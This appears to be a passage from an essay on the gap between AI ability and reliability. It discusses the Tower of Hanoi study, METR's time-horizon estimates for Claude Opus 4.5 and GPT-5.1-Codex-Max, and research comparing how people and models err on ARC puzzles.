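Marcus sees this kind of combination as support for his position. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025), he pointed out that leading models did much better when they could write and run computer code. Because code is symbolic, he counted these as hybrid systems.

Defenders of learning can point out that nobody gave these models a theory of time, space or causes. The models learned from examples how to program and when a program would help. Marcus was right that exact, rule-following computation would remain useful, but hand-written knowledge of each subject has mattered less than many people expected, as Sutton predicted.

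The same disagreement arose over a study by researchers at Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. The models solved small versions and failed on larger ones, even when the prompt explained the method. Marcus presented this as serious evidence against language models, since a short conventional program solves the puzzle every time. But ten discs take 1,023 moves, and a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete them all only about 36% of the time:

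$$0.999^{1023}\approx 0.36$$

Alex Lawsen replied that the models did well when asked to write a program that prints the moves, and that some of the study's other puzzles had no solution. He later said the reply was partly a joke and contained mistakes, but he was right about the unsolvable puzzles. The models' success with programs shows that they could produce the method. Their failure to list the moves still matters to anyone who needs a long series of steps carried out without error.

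However, most of the narrow systems that make absurd errors have no exact check on their output. A computer can verify a proof or run a program, but no set of rules determines whether a dark shape in a corridor is a gun. Engineers can add simple safeguards, such as keeping an object's history when its label changes, as Uber did. These prevent particular mistakes but can't confirm that the label is right.

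### Ability runs ahead of reliability

General-purpose models have gained abilities faster than they have become dependable. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives models software tasks that it has also timed skilled people doing. It then fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes. For success 80% of the time, the estimate was only 27 minutes.

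A curve of the type METR uses can be written as

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

where $t$ is the length of the task and $h$ the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The two estimates for Opus 4.5 give $b\approx 0.58$. If the curve held all the way, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. Nobody should take that number literally, because METR's tasks can't test the curve at that end, and a few faulty tasks could flatten it. But it shows how much a demand for reliability can shrink the range of tasks a model is fit for.

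The ranking of models can also depend on the success rate required. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from the same month, had a shorter limit than Opus 4.5 at 50% success (2 hours 42 minutes) but a slightly longer one at 80% (32 minutes). The second difference means little given the wide margins of error, but it does show that Opus 4.5 was not measurably more reliable despite its large lead in ability. Newer models have longer limits at both success rates, so reliability is improving too, though from a much lower level.

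LeGris and colleagues compared people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles with those of two general-purpose models, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS-120B. For about half of each group's wrong answers, their method found a mistaken rule that produced exactly that answer.

People and models made many of the same kinds of mistakes. Both tended to settle on rules simpler than the correct one, often rules that fit only some of the examples. The most common mistake for both was basing a decision on the wrong feature. In one puzzle, the solver should colour the odd shape out red, but many people coloured the rightmost shape, which was correct in the first two examples but not the third. This is much like the shortcuts that image networks take.

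GPT-OSS-120B solved 25% of the puzzles when set to reason briefly and 72% when set to reason at length. With longer reasoning, its mistaken rules also became more complex. This suggests that some of its errors came from stopping too early rather than from lacking a concept. Narrow image classifiers usually have no setting for how long they reason.

Yet people and models mostly had trouble with different puzzles. On a scale where 1 means that two solvers find exactly the same puzzles hard and 0 means no relation, people and the models scored between 0.30 and 0.34, while the models scored between 0.49 and 0.82 with one another. When the most accurate models got a puzzle wrong, their mistakes were hard to tell from people's, but the puzzles people found hard were still a weak guide to which ones the models would get wrong.

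The study's method can't account for the other half of the wrong answers, which may include the strangest ones. It also relied on language models to propose the mistaken rules and sort them into kinds, and it didn't test the most capable models. Even so, it distinguishes the kind of mistake from the difficulty of the problem, which the phrase "errors no person would make" tends to confuse. A model can make an ordinary kind of mistake on a problem that nearly everyone finds easy.
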